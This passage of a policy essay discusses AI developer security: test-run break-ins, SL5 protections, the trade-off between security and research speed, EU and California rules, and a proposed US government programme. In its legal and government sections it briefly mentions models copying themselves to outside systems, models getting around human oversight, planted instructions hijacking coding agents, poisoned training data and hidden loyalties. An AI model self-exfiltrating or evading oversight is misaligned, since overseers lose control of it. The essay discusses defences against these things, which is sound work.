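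Testing has the same weakness. The internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests was open by mistake, and some of the resulting break-ins happened in April. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reports that Anthropic did not find the break-ins until July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at three developers involved the same outside testing company. If so, a single supplier's mistake can affect much of the industry at once.

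These cases are a good reason to fix ordinary failures first. The fixes take weeks, burden researchers little, and block the first steps of many larger attacks. A company that starts with the lower security levels can also rely more on expert advice, because the experts in both RAND studies agreed far more about those levels than about the higher ones.

But public records leave out most state operations, and no developer is known to have lost control of its weights in any of the cases above. Ordinary failures are clearly common, but they may not be the worst danger.

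A company can tighten permissions and prepare for SL5 at the same time, because the two jobs mostly need different people. Tightening permissions needs security engineers now, while preparing for SL5 means reserving land, negotiating with a chip maker and setting up staff vetting. These preparations cost much less at the planning stage than during construction. The company can decide later whether to live under SL5's restrictions, but it loses that option if it postpones the preparations. A sensible order is therefore toQfix permissions, package rules, suppliers' access and logging straight away while starting the slow preparations for SL5, and to add traffic limits, data records and a few compartments over the next year.

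Delaying defensive work can also disrupt other projects. Mint reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers from their projects to defence after the July incidents. They found several serious problems. A company that had done this work earlier might have needed fewer people and could have chosen a better time.

### Does security help the careless?

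A careful developer that accepts heavy restrictions may fall behind a careless one, which would then build the most powerful model. This objection is serious because the restrictions are burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' highest level of protection for research ideas includes a ban on remote work, limits on travel and possibly living quarters on site. The experts on both sides mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be a heavy burden, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified it.

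A rule that keeps most people and most code away from the newest model may hurt safety research more than other work. Much of that research consists of experiments on the newest model, such as training it differently, examining its internals or testing whether a monitor catches its mistakes.

A rough calculation shows when a developer would gain from security even if it cared only about its lead. Suppose that security slows its research by a fraction s, that its lead is L months, and that a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Security then pays if

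reduction in the yearly chance of theft > 12 × s ÷ L

If security measures slow development by 10 percent and the developer has a six-month lead, they have to cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. With a two-month lead, they have to cut it by 60 points, which few measures could do. If they slow development by only 1 percent, a cut of 2 points is enough with a six-month lead.

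So the objection is fairly strong against costly measures when rivals are close, but weak against cheap ones. The formula leaves out tampering, rogue agents, and the harm a thief could do to everyone else, which doesn't shrink just because a competitor is two months behind. A company in a close race therefore has less reason to pay for heavy security than the public has to want it.

One answer is to prepare without yet imposing the restrictions. Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress, since a company can leave them unused until its models are dangerous enough. This is mostly true of chips and buildings but less true of habits, because staff who have always shared everything can't become discreet in six months. Aschenbrenner's answer is that all American labs should accept the same slowdown, which would require an agreement or a law.

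### What the law requires

Neither of the two main sets of rules comes close to requiring SL5. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 gives more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

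A developer that follows the Code must name the attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It keeps a register of all copies of its weights, encrypts them, restricts access to them and has external testers check its security. It also checks training data for signs of tampering and takes steps to prevent a model from copying itself to outside systems. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days of learning about it. These security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. That exemption makes sense for theft but less sense for tampering, since customers may depend on a less capable model too.

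California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish, and follow, their measures for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. They must also assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

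Both sets of rules concentrate on model weights. Neither requires developers to protect their research methods, and neither specifically requires them to stop planted instructions from hijacking the agents that write their code. The Code covers poisoned data, but California's security clause doesn't mention it. Developers may choose to defend against hostile states, but neither set of rules requires it.

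Better technical standards would help regulators require stronger security. Existing data-centre standards don't treat weights, training runs or a model's saved intermediate versions as critical data, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. They also lack agreed terms for events such as poisoning a training run. Developers either protect an AI cluster like any other data centre or make up their own rules, and inspectors have little to check their security against. The SL5 draft could eventually fill part of this gap.

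### What governments could do

Some of what SL5 requires is beyond a private company. It can't search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant works for a foreign service, and it can't easily persuade a chip maker to redesign a product for a handful of customers. Nevo therefore proposes a two- to three-year national programme in the United States, which would include:

- **Software:** the NSA would help developers to audit their code, and the military research agency DARPA would fund tools for rewriting insecure programs and proving that others are correct.
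- **Hardware:** the government would release some of its own technology against physical tampering and leaking signals, and pay for research that chip makers have little commercial reason to do.
- **Staff:** officials would design background checks for people with sensitive access, possibly with changes to employment law. The nuclear industry already has a precedent.
- **Testing:** the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using methods that commercial testers can't copy.
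- **Buildings:** the government would first pay for small secure sites that can run a finished model but not train one, then for a full-scale data centre costing tens of billions of dollars.

The small sites are probably the best of the building proposals. They would cost far less than the full data centre, reveal design mistakes early, and could protect a model that developers found to be dangerous only after training it. The quarterly attacks would also be valuable soon, because they would give developers evidence about state-level attackers that public records of breaches can't.

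The full data centre is harder to judge. Nevo wants the government to own it and a partnership with industry to run it, much like the national laboratories. That would spare a careful developer from paying for it alone. It would also limit access to the most capable models to very few people, which protects against spies but leaves fewer people able to notice if someone in charge gave a model a hidden loyalty. The programme would need outside inspectors with enough access to check the models as well as the site's security.
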